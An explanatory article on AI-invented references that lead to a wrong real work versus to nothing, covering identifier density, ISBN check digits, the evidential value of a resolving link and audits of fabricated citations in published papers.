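# AI-made references that point to the wrong real thing, compared with references that point to nothing

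## What is the difference between a reference to nothing and a reference to the wrong thing?

A reference is text meant to identify one particular thing, such as a citation to an article, a book's ISBN, the volume and page of a court decision, the name of a software package or a diagnosis code. Language models, the programs behind chatbots like ChatGPT, sometimes make references up. A made-up reference may lead to nothing, or it may lead to something real that the writer didn't mean.

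*Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) gives an example from an experiment in which several versions of ChatGPT drafted legal documents. The citation reads "In re Grand Jury Subpoenas, 995 F.2d 348, 352–53 (2d Cir. 1993)". It points to page 348 of volume 995 of the Federal Reporter, second series, a printed collection of US federal court decisions, and the brackets give the appeals court and the year. That page exists, but the case on it is Malcolm v. National Gypsum Co., which has nothing to do with grand juries. Decisions posted by the New York Courts cite Malcolm as starting on page 346, and judges there use it when deciding whether several asbestos plaintiffs should share one trial.

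By contrast, "446 Cal. Rptr. 4th 183" has the form of a California citation, but the volume doesn't exist. Liu and colleagues deliberately made it up for a test set by altering a genuine citation. The two strings look equally credible, and a reader can tell them apart only by looking them up.

### Identifiers, registries and resolving

An identifier is a short string that an organization assigns to one thing. Books have ISBNs, articles have DOIs (digital object identifiers) or PMIDs (numbers in PubMed, the medical literature index), and diagnoses in American hospitals have ICD-10-CM codes. A registry is a list or database that records which identifiers are in use and what each stands for. The public index from which programmers download packages is a registry, and bound volumes serve as one for court decisions.

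An identifier resolves when it leads to an existing entry in the registry. According to the DOI Foundation's *Resolution*, a DOI is sent to a network service, which returns current information about the thing it identifies, such as its web location. The service receives only the DOI, not the writer's intended source, so a successful lookup shows only that something exists at that address.

Whether a reference resolves also depends on where and when someone looks it up. An index that lists cases only by their first page would return nothing for 995 F.2d 348, because Malcolm starts two pages earlier, but a reader who turned to that page in the bound volume would find the middle of the opinion. According to *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026), 10.1% of the web links that OpenAI's deep research tool cited did not resolve, but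 only 3.5% counted as hallucinated. Many of the other broken links presumably once worked.

### Why a model writes references that merely look right

Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, define a language model as a probability distribution over sequences of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model learns from a large body of text which sequences are likely. Without a lookup tool, it writes a citation the way it writes anything else, by producing a likely continuation. After "995 F.2d", a three-digit number is very likely, and the model doesn't check that number against the Federal Reporter.

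In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked three models for the title of Kalai's doctoral dissertation, with no web search. All three gave wrong titles that sounded scholarly, such as GPT-4o's "Boosting, Online Algorithms, and Other Topics in Machine Learning". Kalai and colleagues partly blame the usual way of grading models, which gives a point for a right answer and nothing for "I don't know", so guessing never lowers a model's score.

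Scholarly references should be easier for a model to get right than most facts. Kalai and Vempala proved that, under certain assumptions, a well-calibrated model must invent arbitrary facts at a rate close to the share of such facts that appear exactly once in its training text. What a stranger ate for lunch may appear only once, but a published paper appears in other papers' bibliographies, on its authors' CVs and in several indexes, so the theorem does not imply that a model must invent references. Kalai and Vempala suggest that one possible cause is limited capacity, since the model has a great deal else to store.

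The evidence on which works models get right fits that suggestion. Niimi (2025), in *Hallucinations in Bibliographic Recommendation*, had GPT-4.1 recommend 100 papers across twenty computing topics and compared each with the real record. Among the 81 that corresponded to a real paper, the match was closer for papers with more citations (a correlation of 0.75 with the logarithm of the citation count), and past about 1,000 citations the model reproduced the details almost word for word. *GhostCite* (2026) reports a similar pattern: across repeated runs, famous papers kept coming back while invented ones tended to change. For less famous works, a model tends to combine pieces of real references. One of Niimi's examples is a nonexistent 2010 article on customer data, which combined the names of two researchers who really had written together, the name of a real journal and a phrase from somebody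 else's title.

One part of a reference can be wrong while another is right. In *Where Fake Citations Are Made*, Chen, Quan and colleagues (2026) collected 108,000 references that nine fairly small open models wrote from memory, and checked them field by field. When asked for fifteen references at a time, the strongest model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, got the DOI right in 53.5% of them, the title in 40.2%, the authors in 13.1%, and everything in 8.0%. So at least 13 in every 100 of its references must have had a DOI that passed the check and a title that failed it.

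Models with web search have sources to copy from, but the search-equipped systems in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations* still hallucinated between 3.0% and 13.3% of the links they cited.

### The classes of bad reference

| Class | What a lookup leads to | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | The thing meant | *The C Programming Language* with ISBN 978-0-13-110362-7 |
| Unresolvable | Nothing | An install command for a package name that nobody has registered |
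| Wrong-object, mismatched | Another real thing, which clashes with the rest of the reference | *Introduction to Algorithms* with ISBN 978-0-13-110362-7 |
| Wrong-object, consistent | Another real thing, with no clash | E10.9, the code for type 1 diabetes, on the chart of a patient with type 2 |
| Distorted | The right thing, with some details wrong | *The C Programming Language* by Kernighan and Pike (Ritchie was the co-author) |
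| Unsupported | The right thing, which does not back the claim | A real judgment, correctly cited, for a rule it does not contain |

*Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (Ansari, 2026) examines 100 invented citations that got past the reviewers of NeurIPS 2025, a leading AI conference. One example points to the wrong real paper. It names five authors and a paper called "Efficient few-shot learning with EFL", and gives a valid number on the preprint server arXiv, but the number leads to *Pre-train, Prompt, and Predict* (2021), a survey of methods for prompting language models, by different people.

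A reference is hard to classify when its identifier leads to a real work but its title may not. Morley, in *The fake citation landscape*, describes a cited article on thyroid nodules whose DOI opens a different article, while the article as described does not seem to exist. It could be counted as a reference to nothing because of its title or as a reference to the wrong thing because of its DOI. The sensible convention is to go by the identifier, since that is what a reader clicks on, but not everyone does. Ansari coded a citation with invented authors, an invented title and a working preprint number primarily as a total fabrication, with the working number as a secondary trait. Anyone comparing counts from different studies has to check which part of the reference the researchers used to classify it.

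The boundary of the distorted class is also unclear. Ansari's clearest example is a citation to MuSR, a real paper on testing the reasoning of language models. The citation leaves out two authors, adds one who had no part in the paper and gives the wrong conference and year, but a search for the title still finds the paper. When a citation has more serious errors, it gets hard to tell whether it refers to a real work. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) sorts unverified citations by how closely they match something in a database. It classed 58.3% as probably real papers, 31% as corrupted versions of real titles and only 6.0% as fabrications, while Ansari put total fabrication at 66%. The 2026 paper sampled raw model output and Ansari sampled citations that survived into print, but much of the gap probably comes from how they measured fabrication. A plausible invented title shares words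 with some real title in any large database, so a similarity score tends to match almost any citation to a real work.

People who count these errors also disagree about which ones to include. *CiteAudit* (2026) calls a citation hallucinated if no authoritative source satisfies all its essential fields, so an invented article and a real one with the wrong authors both count. A court counted fewer errors in an order that Spill reprinted in *Court finds AI hallucinations in filing by former state senate candidate*. It fined the filer $2,500 for fabricated citations, but counted only cases that nobody could locate, not real cases with the wrong page, the wrong name or a misstated holding. The choice also affected which citation checker ranked first in *HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026), a benchmark of 2,526 bibliography entries. A different checker came out on top when the researchers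 treated flags on real works with wrong details as false accusations.

An unsupported citation names a real source that does not support the claim it is cited for. In *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson describe a lawyer who cited Blackwell v. Eskin, a real Pennsylvania decision, for the rule that a plaintiff must show the precise content of a defamatory statement. The decision contains no such rule. They explain that a database lookup can expose a missing case or a mismatched name, but someone has to read the opinion to find this kind of error.

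### Redundancy is what gives a mismatch away

A checker can catch the grand jury citation without knowing any law, because the citation identifies its target once by name and once by volume and page, and the two don't match. Only the name is wrong for that page, since Malcolm is also a Second Circuit decision from 1993. Without the name, "995 F.2d 348 (2d Cir. 1993)" is a consistent wrong reference, because its parts all match but it still leads to the asbestos case.

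Redundancy also lets readers repair a wrong reference. The checking program that Liu and colleagues tested found an error in a brief from before the chatbot era, in which a human author had cited Vela v. City of Houston at 216 F.3d 659 instead of 276 F.3d 659. The name was enough to find the case, but a reader with only the wrong number would have had no way to identify it.

Diagnosis codes and package names often appear without a description. E10.9 is a valid code for type 1 diabetes, but the code alone can't show that the patient has type 2. A programmer who wants PyJWT, a Python library for handling login tokens, and types "jwt" will get a different library with that name. The last digit of an ISBN is calculated from the other digits, so it helps catch typing errors but carries no information about the title. Finding errors like these requires knowing what the writer meant. The surrounding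 text sometimes makes this clear, but a checker that reads only the reference will miss it. For example, a patient's chart may mention type 2 diabetes in the doctor's notes, and a legal brief may discuss grand juries for three pages before the citation.

### Measuring what a checker catches

Two rates describe how well a checker, which can be a person or a program, spots bad references. The detection rate, which many papers call recall, is the share of bad references that the checker flags. The false-positive rate is the share of good references that it flags. Suppose a checker examines 20 bad references and 80 good ones, and flags 15 of the bad ones and 4 of the good ones. Its detection rate is 15 out of 20, or 75%, and its false-positive rate is 4 out of 80, or 5%.

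A detection rate means little by itself, since a checker that flags every reference catches 100% of the bad ones. Kim and colleagues found that the smaller open models they tried flagged more than 95% of entries. Even a low false-positive rate can be a problem when bad references are rare. Kim and colleagues consider it realistic for 2% of references at a conference to be bad. At that rate, 1,000 references would include 20 bad ones. The checker above would catch 15 of them but also flag 49 of the 980 good ones, so about three in four flags would be false alarms.

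An overall detection rate can hide how well a checker catches each kind of bad reference. If 10 of the 20 bad references pointed to nothing and 10 pointed to the wrong thing, the checker could have reached the same 75% by catching all of the first kind and half of the second. The false-positive rate can't be split this way, because it is measured on good references, which have neither kind of error.

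### What it would mean for the wrong thing to mislead more

References to the wrong object may mislead more than references that don't resolve. Ansari calls this "false verifiability" and argues that a reviewer who clicks the link and sees a real paper may stop checking. This is a reasonable guess, but the NeurIPS citations cannot confirm it because nobody observed whether the reviewers clicked the links. A citation whose author was given as "Firstname Lastname" also got through the same review, which suggests that the reviewers were not checking references.

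A reference to the wrong thing may be easier to recognize as an error than a reference to nothing. Kim and colleagues point out that any single database lacks many real papers, so failing to find a paper there doesn't prove that it doesn't exist. Finding something else instead can show that the reference is wrong. In *Oozing Into the Courts*, the UIC Law Library describes a judge in an immigration bond dispute who looked for a cited case called Taylor v. Hott and found Atkins v. CGI Technologies & Solutions, which is about commercial arbitration. The judge could find no Taylor v. Hott in the Sixth Circuit and concluded that AI had probably produced the citation.

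"Mislead more" can also mean several things. It can mean that checkers miss wrong-object references more often, and testing that requires giving the same checker both kinds. It can mean that a missed one does more harm. Software may reject a diagnosis code that does not exist, while a real code such as E10.9 can stay in the wrong patient's record for years. Or it can mean that a working reference makes the claim beside it more believable, which a researcher could test by showing readers the same claim with a dead link and with a live but irrelevant one. The answers can differ, since a wrong page number in a footnote might escape nearly every reader without harming any of them.

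## Why do invented identifiers land on real things?

Invented identifiers land on real things partly because some registries are nearly full. Density is the share of well-formed identifiers in a scheme that are in use. If a scheme allows 1,000 numbers and 900 are in use, its density is 90%, and a number picked at random leads to a real entry nine times out of ten. The schemes that scholars, librarians and lawyers use range from nearly full to almost empty.

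| Scheme | Form | Density |
|---|---|---|
| PMID | A whole number, now up to eight digits | Nearly 100% up to the newest number |
| arXiv number | Year, month and a five-digit count | At most about 22% overall, nearly 100% among low counts |
| DOI | A prefix and a free-form ending | Close to zero |
| ISBN | Twelve digits and a check digit | Up to about 96% in one Spanish publisher's block |
| Law report | Volume and page | Nearly 100% if any page of a case counts, much lower if only first pages count |

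### Full and empty registries

PubMed numbers its records from 1 upwards. LIMSWiki's *PubMed* gives a total of more than 40 million records in March 2025, when the newest record numbers (PMIDs) were also around 40 million. PubMed's own figure is 39 million, which would still mean that about 97% of the numbers are in use. According to CSULB's *What is PMID?*, a university library's help page, PubMed never reuses a number, so a deleted record leaves a permanent gap. There are few such gaps, so anyone who types a number below the current maximum into PubMed's search box will almost certainly get an article.

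A wrong PMID is therefore usually another article's PMID. *Evaluating the Citation Accuracy of ChatGPT-5* checked the 2,736 references ChatGPT-5 gave when asked about 70 orthopaedic recommendations. Graders judged only 195 to be fabricated but found 1,020 wrong PMIDs, more errors than in any other part of the reference. Even if every fabricated reference had a wrong PMID, at least 825 wrong PMIDs were attached to real works. Unless many of those were blank or too high to have been assigned, most probably led to another article.

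An arXiv number gives the year and month of a preprint, followed by a five-digit count that restarts every month. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (2026) covers 1,465,145 arXiv manuscripts from January 2020 to August 2025, or about 21,500 a month. The count can go up to 99,999, so at most about 22% of the possible numbers are in use, and fewer if the total includes manuscripts that arXiv rejected. But the real papers are all at the bottom of the range, so an invented number with a count of 8,000 leads to a paper in each of those months, while one with a count of 60,000 never does.

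In law reports, the density of real targets depends on whether any page of a decision counts as a hit or only the first. The second series of the Federal Reporter ran to 999 volumes, most well over a thousand pages long, so almost any combination of a three-digit volume and a three-digit page exists. Nearly every page falls inside some decision, but if decisions averaged eight pages, only about one page in eight would begin one. The grand jury citation pointed to a page that doesn't begin a decision.

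An invented page number in conference proceedings can also land on a real paper. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), a study of references in computing education research, describes a reference with a real title, the right conference and entirely wrong authors. The reference cites page 974 of the 2023 proceedings of SIGCSE, a computing education conference. The researchers treated the page number as invalid because no paper starts there. But if the volume runs that far, page 974 is probably in the middle of a different paper.

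DOIs are at the other extreme, where most random changes lead nowhere. A DOI has a prefix, which usually belongs to a publisher, and an ending that the publisher can choose more or less freely. An ending of just eight letters or digits allows about 2.8 trillion combinations under a single prefix, while only hundreds of millions of DOIs exist.

Human errors show this. *Identifying and correcting invalid citations due to DOI errors in Crossref data* (2021) examines broken DOIs in data from Crossref, the main organization that registers DOIs for scholarly work. One recurring error was extra text at the end of a real DOI, such as the year in "10.1021/bi3013565(2012)". The altered DOI resolved to nothing, so the error was easy to find. A wrong digit in a PMID would have produced a working link to another article. Some of the DOIs that had failed worked when the researchers tried them again months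 later, so even a failed DOI lookup isn't always final.

### ISBNs and the check digit

A 13-digit ISBN has five parts. ISBNLab's *El espacio* breaks down the number of a Spanish book, 978-84-1318-961-1. The 978 marks it as a book, 84 stands for Spain, 1318 for the publisher and 961 for the title, and the final 1 is a check digit. A publisher with a four-digit number has three digits left for titles, so it can number 1,000 books before it needs another block.

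In 2023 a forum user reported asking ChatGPT for collections of science fiction stories in Spanish, with ISBNs. The user couldn't find the most interesting one anywhere and wrote to the publisher, who replied that no such book existed. The publisher added that the last digit of the ISBN was wrong, and that the corrected number, 9788477028383, belonged to a novel by Henry James. The user's machine translation calls the novel "The Holy Fountain", which is evidently *The Sacred Fount* (1901). The link between the number and the novel rests on the publisher's reply as the user quoted it.

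The ISBN that ChatGPT invented matched a real book because it began with a real publisher's prefix, and most numbers under that prefix are probably in use. The bookshop Documenta lists books from the Spanish publisher Valdemar whose ISBNs all start with 978-84-7702, as does the number in the forum post. A book by William Godwin, published in March 2025, has title number 964. If Valdemar assigns its numbers in order and skips few of them, about 96% of the block is now in use, and almost any three digits after the prefix would have matched one of its books. The invented anthology had title number 838, well inside the range.

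The check digit is the only obstacle. To calculate it, multiply the first twelve digits by 1 and 3 in turn and add up the results:

9 + 21 + 8 + 24 + 4 + 21 + 7 + 0 + 2 + 24 + 3 + 24 = 147

The last digit has to bring the total, here 147, up to a multiple of ten. The next multiple is 150, so the last digit must be 3, and software that checks the sum will reject the other nine digits.

This check catches every single-digit error, because changing one digit can't change the total by a multiple of ten. It also catches most swaps of neighbouring digits. A swap changes the total by twice the difference between the two digits, so it goes unnoticed only when they differ by exactly 5. In the Henry James number, swapping the first 8 and the 3 in the title number turns 838 into 388 and lowers the total from 147 to 137, so the check digit is still 3. The new number, 9788477023883, passes the check and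 would lead to whatever Valdemar published as number 388.

The last digit of a thirteen-digit ISBN is a check digit. Only one of its ten possible values is valid for any given first twelve digits, so a random string of thirteen digits has a one in ten chance of passing the check. A model that invents an ISBN in Valdemar's block without calculating the check digit should therefore match a real book about 10% of the time, not 96%. A search tool that corrected the last digit would undo most of that protection. The publisher made this correction by hand, and it turned a number that matched no book into the ISBN of a Henry James book. PMIDs, arXiv numbers and most DOIs have no check digit.

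### How a model composes an identifier

Density is the chance that a random identifier resolves, but the identifiers a model invents are far from random. For DOIs, the probability *r* that an invented identifier resolves can be much higher than the density.

The Crossref study includes a real DOI, 10.1016/j.jlumin.2004.10.018. The prefix 10.1016 belongs to the publisher Elsevier, "jlumin" stands for the Journal of Luminescence, and 2004.10 looks like a date. Only the last three digits identify the article. A model generates the string from left to right, and its training text contains the beginning far more often than the end because thousands of articles share that beginning. The model is therefore likely to get the publisher and journal right and make up the last few digits.

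Suppose that 40 articles have DOIs with the same beginning and endings from 001 to 040. A random three-digit ending would match one of them 4% of the time. A model that has learned to keep endings between 001 and 050 would match one 80% of the time, because its guesses fall where the real DOIs cluster, even though nearly all possible DOIs are unused. *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026) reports invented DOIs that began with 10.1002/adma, the real prefix and code for the journal *Advanced Materials*, but led to a different paper from the one cited.

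According to the same paper's summary of earlier studies, when a model cites a real work, the title is the most accurate field and the DOI the least. This fits the account above, since a title is made of meaningful words and the end of a DOI is often arbitrary. But in the experiment by Chen, Quan and colleagues, the strongest model got more DOIs right than titles.

Models also reuse real journals and publishers when they invent a work. Walters and Wilder (2023), in *Fabrication and errors in the bibliographic citations generated by ChatGPT*, checked 222 works cited by GPT-3.5 and 414 cited by GPT-4. Only 2% of the fabricated articles named a journal that didn't exist, and none of the fabricated books had an invented publisher. Book chapters were an exception. GPT-3.5 invented the whole book for 57% of its fabricated chapters, and GPT-4 for 19%. When the journal is real, the most natural DOI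 for an invented article contains that journal's code, which puts it among the DOIs of the journal's real articles.

Zhao, Tang and Qian (2026), in *Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?*, describe similar recombination in 17,443 citations from four models, including real surnames in new combinations and real venues for invented papers. One of their experiments shows that a model can follow a pattern closely without getting the facts right. When they told the models to cite only work from a given range of years, at most 2.6% of citations were outside that range. But the share that matched an existing paper fell from 38.1% to 11.9% for Claude Sonnet, and from 23.5% to 1.9% for GPT-4o.

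A model asked to invent something sometimes reproduces something real. While building HALLMARK, Kim and colleagues had a model write invented bibliography entries, then discarded about 12% of them because they matched real papers. For test entries whose DOIs were supposed to lead nowhere, they used prefixes that don't exist. That is a safe way to get a dead DOI, but many of the DOIs that models invent have a real prefix and a doubtful ending.

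A model may also remember a whole identifier and attach it to the wrong work. Such an identifier resolves even if most possible identifiers in the registry are unused. This probably explains the invented few-shot learning paper in Ansari's sample, whose arXiv number led to a widely cited survey on a closely related subject. Most arXiv papers are on other subjects, such as physics or mathematics, so a random number would have been unlikely to lead to such a similar paper. Ansari found four citations whose main fault was a valid identifier for another paper, and suggests that they reflect something systematic in how models produce citations. Four cases are too few to show how often models recall a real identifier rather than produce one by chance.

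Invented identifiers can also match real things outside scholarship. A made-up package name built from common programming words may already belong to a real package, and a diagnosis code with one wrong character may still be a valid code for a related disease.

*Structural Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a small experiment that allows a direct estimate of *r* for DOIs. Researchers had a model reconstruct the bibliographic details of 50 publications from Dimensions, a research database. The model left the DOI blank for 38 of them and gave wrong DOIs for the other 12. Eight of those didn't resolve and four led to other records, so *r* was 4 out of 12, or about 33%. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 14% to 61%, but even 14% is far above the density of DOIs.

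### What a successful lookup is worth

Suppose a model gives 1,000 references, half correct and half invented, and every correct one resolves. If *r* is 0.9, 450 of the 500 invented references resolve too. Of the 950 references that resolve, 500 are correct, so such a reference has a 53% chance of being correct, up only slightly from 50% before anyone looked it up. If *r* is 0.01, only five invented references resolve, and the chance rises to 500 out of 505, or 99%.

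In general, if *a* is the share of references that are correct, then

P(correct given that it resolves) = *a* / (*a* + (1 − *a*)*r*)

If a fraction *r* of invented identifiers resolve, a successful lookup multiplies the odds that a reference is correct by 1/*r*. That factor is 100 when *r* is 0.01, but only 1.1 when *r* is 0.9. So a working PMID is weak evidence by itself, because nearly every plausible number works. A working DOI is better evidence, though much weaker than the size of the DOI system might suggest.

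The result also depends heavily on how reliable the model was to begin with:

| Share correct before the lookup | *r* = 0.9 | *r* = 0.33 | *r* = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 11% | 25% | 92% |
| 50% | 53% | 75% | 99% |
| 90% | 91% | 96% | 99.9% |

The starting share of fabricated references varies a lot with what the user asks for. In *Influence of Topic Familiarity and Prompt Specificity on Citation Fabrication*, GPT-4o fabricated 1 of 35 references in a general review of major depressive disorder, but 11 of 24 in a specialized review of binge eating disorder. The share also varies with the date of the cited work. In *GhostCite*, the rate of hallucinated citations rose from 27.61% for works dated 2000 to 98.75% for works dated 2025, most of which were too recent to be in the models' training data. If *r* were one third in both years, a reference with a working DOI would have an 89% chance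 of being correct for a work dated 2000 and a 4% chance for one dated 2025.

The formula assumes that correct references always resolve, but some don't, for example because a database is incomplete. If only a share *c* of them resolve, *ac* replaces *a* in the numerator and in the first term of the denominator. With *a* at 0.5 and *r* at one third, lowering *c* from 1 to 0.9 only reduces the answer from 75% to 73%. The formula also assumes that the checker tests only whether the identifier resolves. Comparing the title in the record with the title in the reference would expose many of the wrong references.

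Some researchers have counted references without checking whether each DOI's record matched the citation. Kim, Kipchumba and Min (2025), in *Geographic Variation in LLM DOI Fabrication*, collected 3,451 citations from four models and treated a DOI as valid if Crossref returned a complete record for it. They acknowledge that they didn't check for a match and that they have probably underestimated fabrication substantially. The sample sizes in their statistical tests imply that 1,172 of 3,248 DOIs resolved, or 36%.

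That 36% includes both the correct DOIs and the wrong ones that happened to work, so it equals *a* + (1 − *a*)*r*. If *r* was 1%, about 35% of the DOIs were correct. If *r* was one third, as in the Dimensions experiment, only about 4% were. We can't tell which is right from the 36% alone, but *r* can't have been higher than 36% for the four models taken together, and it would be that high only if every DOI was wrong.

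## How often do invented scholarly and book references lead to a real but unrelated work?

In one of the few studies that followed the links, about two thirds of the DOIs on invented articles led to real but unrelated articles. For *Influence of Topic Familiarity and Prompt Specificity on Citation Fabrication*, Linardon and colleagues had GPT-4o write six short literature reviews on three mental disorders in June 2025. The researchers searched for each of the 176 citations in Google Scholar, Scopus, PubMed and other databases. If they found nothing, they checked the journal issue where the article should have appeared. They judged 35 citations to be fabricated, 33 of which had DOIs. Of those DOIs, 21 (64%) opened unrelated journal articles and 12 didn't work.

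With only 33 DOIs, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 47% to 78%. The uncertainty is somewhat larger than that range suggests because the citations came from six reviews. The 21 misleading DOIs made up about one in eight citations in those reviews.

Linardon and colleagues also found wrong DOIs in citations to real works. Of the 135 such citations that included a DOI, 51 had the wrong one. The study counted dead DOIs and misdirected ones together, so the total number that led to another article is known only as a range. GPT-4o gave 168 DOIs in all, and 84 were wrong. Between 21 and 72 of those led to another article. This means that between 54% and 80% of the working DOIs led to the article described.

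### How much the rate varies

The Dimensions experiment in *Structural Hallucination in Large Language Models* found a lower rate, with 4 of 12 wrong DOIs leading to other records. That model was filling in details of real publications, while GPT-4o's 33 DOIs were for articles it had made up. Both samples are small enough that the underlying rates could be the same.

Some models' invented DOIs rarely lead to a real article. *Geographic Variation in LLM DOI Fabrication* asked four models for citations on how people in a particular country look for and use information. About 87% of the DOIs that Gemini-2.0-flash-lite gave for India, Kenya and Bangladesh failed, so at most 13% of its invented ones can have led to a real article. Nearly all of the model's DOIs for Bangladesh failed, so hardly any of the invented ones can have done so.

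The rate for all four models together is at most 36%, well below GPT-4o's 64%. GPT-4o may have been better at reproducing how well-known psychology and psychiatry journals number their articles, which would have put its invented DOIs closer to real ones. Nobody has tested this by giving the same model both tasks.

*BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* labels invented values separately from values taken from another paper. In one example, a model gave a DOI containing the code of the *International Journal of Urology* for an abstract in the *Journal of Clinical Oncology*. The labels are harder to apply when a paper has two DOIs. In some cases, a model gave the preprint's DOI while the answer key had the published version's. An AI judge treated these as different papers, but a human checker recognized them as the same work. Counts of wrong-object references will be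 too high if they include such cases.

### Earlier chatbots, PubMed numbers and books

Early chatbots gave fewer links, so fewer of their invented references could lead to an unrelated work. In April 2023, for *Fabrication and errors in the bibliographic citations generated by ChatGPT*, Walters and Wilder had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 write short papers on 42 topics. GPT-3.5 invented 55% of the works it cited and GPT-4 invented 18%. Links accompanied 18% of GPT-3.5's invented works and 8% of GPT-4's, about 28 links in all. Walters and Wilder recorded only whether each link led to the cited work, so their results don't separate dead links from links that opened something else. Two years later, Linardon and colleagues gave GPT-4o similar prompts, and 33 of its 35 invented citations had a DOI.

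However, early reports did describe links to unrelated papers. Linardon and colleagues describe a study by McGowan and colleagues in which Google's Bard chatbot gave ten references on hallucinations in schizophrenia. None was accurate, and several linked to unrelated papers. On a narrower topic, Bard gave five references with the wrong authors, but all five linked to real papers with the right titles.

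Wrong PMIDs also appeared early. Walters and Wilder summarize a study by Bhattacharyya and colleagues in which 47% of 115 medical references from GPT-3.5 were fabricated. Of the references to real works, 87% had at least one of seven kinds of error, which included wrong PMIDs. Since nearly all PMIDs are in use, most of the wrong ones probably led to other articles. People's mistakes have the same effect. *Generation of a cleaned dataset listing Avon Longitudinal Study* reports that some PMIDs had lost digits in the publication list of a long-running British study of parents and children, and that the shortened numbers were valid PMIDs for other publications.

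There is less evidence about books. Walters and Wilder found that GPT-3.5 invented 23% of the 78 books it cited, and GPT-4 invented 8% of the 126 it cited. But the citations followed American Psychological Association style, which leaves out ISBNs, so there were none to look up.

In the Valdemar example, a model that guesses the check digit should hit a real book in that publisher's block about 10% of the time, while one that calculates it correctly should do so about 96% of the time. Models that are better at arithmetic may therefore produce more ISBNs that lead to the wrong book, even if they don't invent more books. A test of this would have to count three outcomes separately: numbers that fail the check, numbers that pass but have no book, and numbers that belong to another book.

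### Models from 2025

Models released in 2025 still invented many references when they wrote from memory, but the larger tests mostly compared titles. *GhostCite* collected 331,809 citations from 13 models, nearly all released that year, and could not match about half of them to a real title. The unmatched share ranged from 14% for DeepSeek to 95% for Tencent's Hunyuan, with 22% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 51% for GPT-5. The prompt asked for each work's author, title, venue, year and type, but not its DOI, so the experiment couldn't measure where invented DOIs lead.

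*Citing Less Critically* (2026) has the same limitation. Researchers had six models suggest citations for 63,944 passages, then searched Dimensions for them and found 70.5% of GPT-5.1's and 39.5% of Claude 3.5 Haiku's. They then took 100 of the missing titles from each of these two models and had another AI model search the web for them. In these samples, 79 of GPT-5.1's titles and 97 of Claude 3.5 Haiku's were either nonexistent works or real works with inaccurate titles. If the samples are typical, about 23% of all GPT-5.1's citations and 59% of Claude 3.5 Haiku's had one of these problems.

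*Hallucination Rate of Peer-Reviewed Citations Generated by Large Language Models* tested models on neurocritical care and found that 27% of GPT's references and 50% of Grok's were fabricated.

Physics looks very different at first. *AI's Capability in Assisting Scientific Research in Physics, Astrophysics, and Cosmology I* (2026) examines 641 references that mid-2025 models found for literature reviews but human reviewers had not. Only 22 (3%) cited a nonexistent paper, while 408 (64%) cited a real paper with at least one wrong detail. The researchers could identify the real paper from a working DOI or link for 399 of those 408.

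But if a model attached a working link to an invented title, the researchers may have taken the linked article for the real paper and recorded the title as an error. Some of the 64% could therefore be invented references linked to the wrong paper, though many are probably references to real papers with a wrong year or page number. One system, Deep Research, could search and check its sources more thoroughly than the ordinary chat models, and it made markedly fewer errors.

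### Invented references in published papers

Authors and editors remove some invented references before publication, so rates in published papers are far lower than in raw model output. In a 2026 letter to *The Lancet*, Topaz and colleagues reported on about 2.5 million papers from the open-access part of PubMed Central, a free archive of biomedical articles. According to Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026), one in 277 papers from the first seven weeks of 2026 cited a paper that didn't exist. The rate was one in 458 in 2025 and one in 2,828 in 2023. In total, the researchers found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers. (Retraction Watch gives the first number as 4,406, apparently because two digits got swapped.)

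CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026) describes how the researchers' software looked up the identifier attached to each reference and compared the record it found with the details in the citing paper. If they didn't match, the software searched PubMed, Crossref, OpenAlex and Google Scholar for the work described. If no database had the work, the researchers counted the reference as fabricated. If the work existed but the identifier was wrong, they counted it as a reference error and did not include it in the 4,046 fabricated references.

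By this rule, an invented title with a working identifier is a fabrication. All or nearly all of the 4,046 must have been of this kind. HealthDay's *Audit study reveals fabricated references used in number of medical papers* (2026) reports that the researchers checked only the 97.1 million references that had a PMID and excluded the other 23%, so an invented reference without a PMID could not be counted. News reports described the 4,046 as references to papers that don't exist, which is true of their titles, but their PMIDs make them wrong-object references.

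The PMIDs may not have come from a language model. A reader who commented on Retraction Watch's article suggested that publishers or PubMed Central had added many of them automatically by matching each reference to the most similar record. If so, a model invented the article and other software then linked it to a real one. The audit can't show how often this happened, so it also can't show how often models themselves produce a real but wrong PMID.

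*LLM hallucinations in the wild* reports a larger audit, covering 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from arXiv, bioRxiv, SSRN and PubMed Central. The researchers searched for each title in several databases and measured the share they couldn't find. Some titles couldn't be found even before language models came into wide use, because of incomplete databases or errors in reading the references, so the researchers counted only the excess over that earlier rate as hallucinated. By August 2025 the excess was 0.39% of references on arXiv, 0.21% on bioRxiv, 1.91% on SSRN and 0.27% in PubMed Central. They estimated a total of 146,932 hallucinated references for 2025, assuming the trends continued to the end of the year.

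This method gives a total for the whole collection but doesn't identify which references were hallucinated. It also ignores identifiers, so an invented title adds to the total whether its DOI is dead, missing or working, and a real title with another paper's DOI counts as found.

The two audits' rates for PubMed Central differ by a factor of about twenty. Topaz and colleagues found 51.3 fabricated references per 10,000 papers at the end of 2025. They checked an average of 39 references per paper, so about 0.013% of the checked references were fabricated, compared with 0.27% in the other audit. Much of the gap probably comes from references without PMIDs, since an invented article has no PMID. Topaz and colleagues may also have missed many cases among the references they did check. According to Practical Neurology (2026), they estimated that 91% of the references their audit flagged were in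 fact bad, but they did not estimate the share of bad references it caught.

### Wholly invented or partly real?

Smaller audits give more detail about each bad reference. Ansari gave each of the 100 invented NeurIPS citations a main label and a second label. The main label was total fabrication for 66 citations and identifier hijacking, which means a valid identifier that belongs to another paper, for four. Identifier hijacking was the second label for another 29, so 33 of the 100 had a working identifier for the wrong paper.

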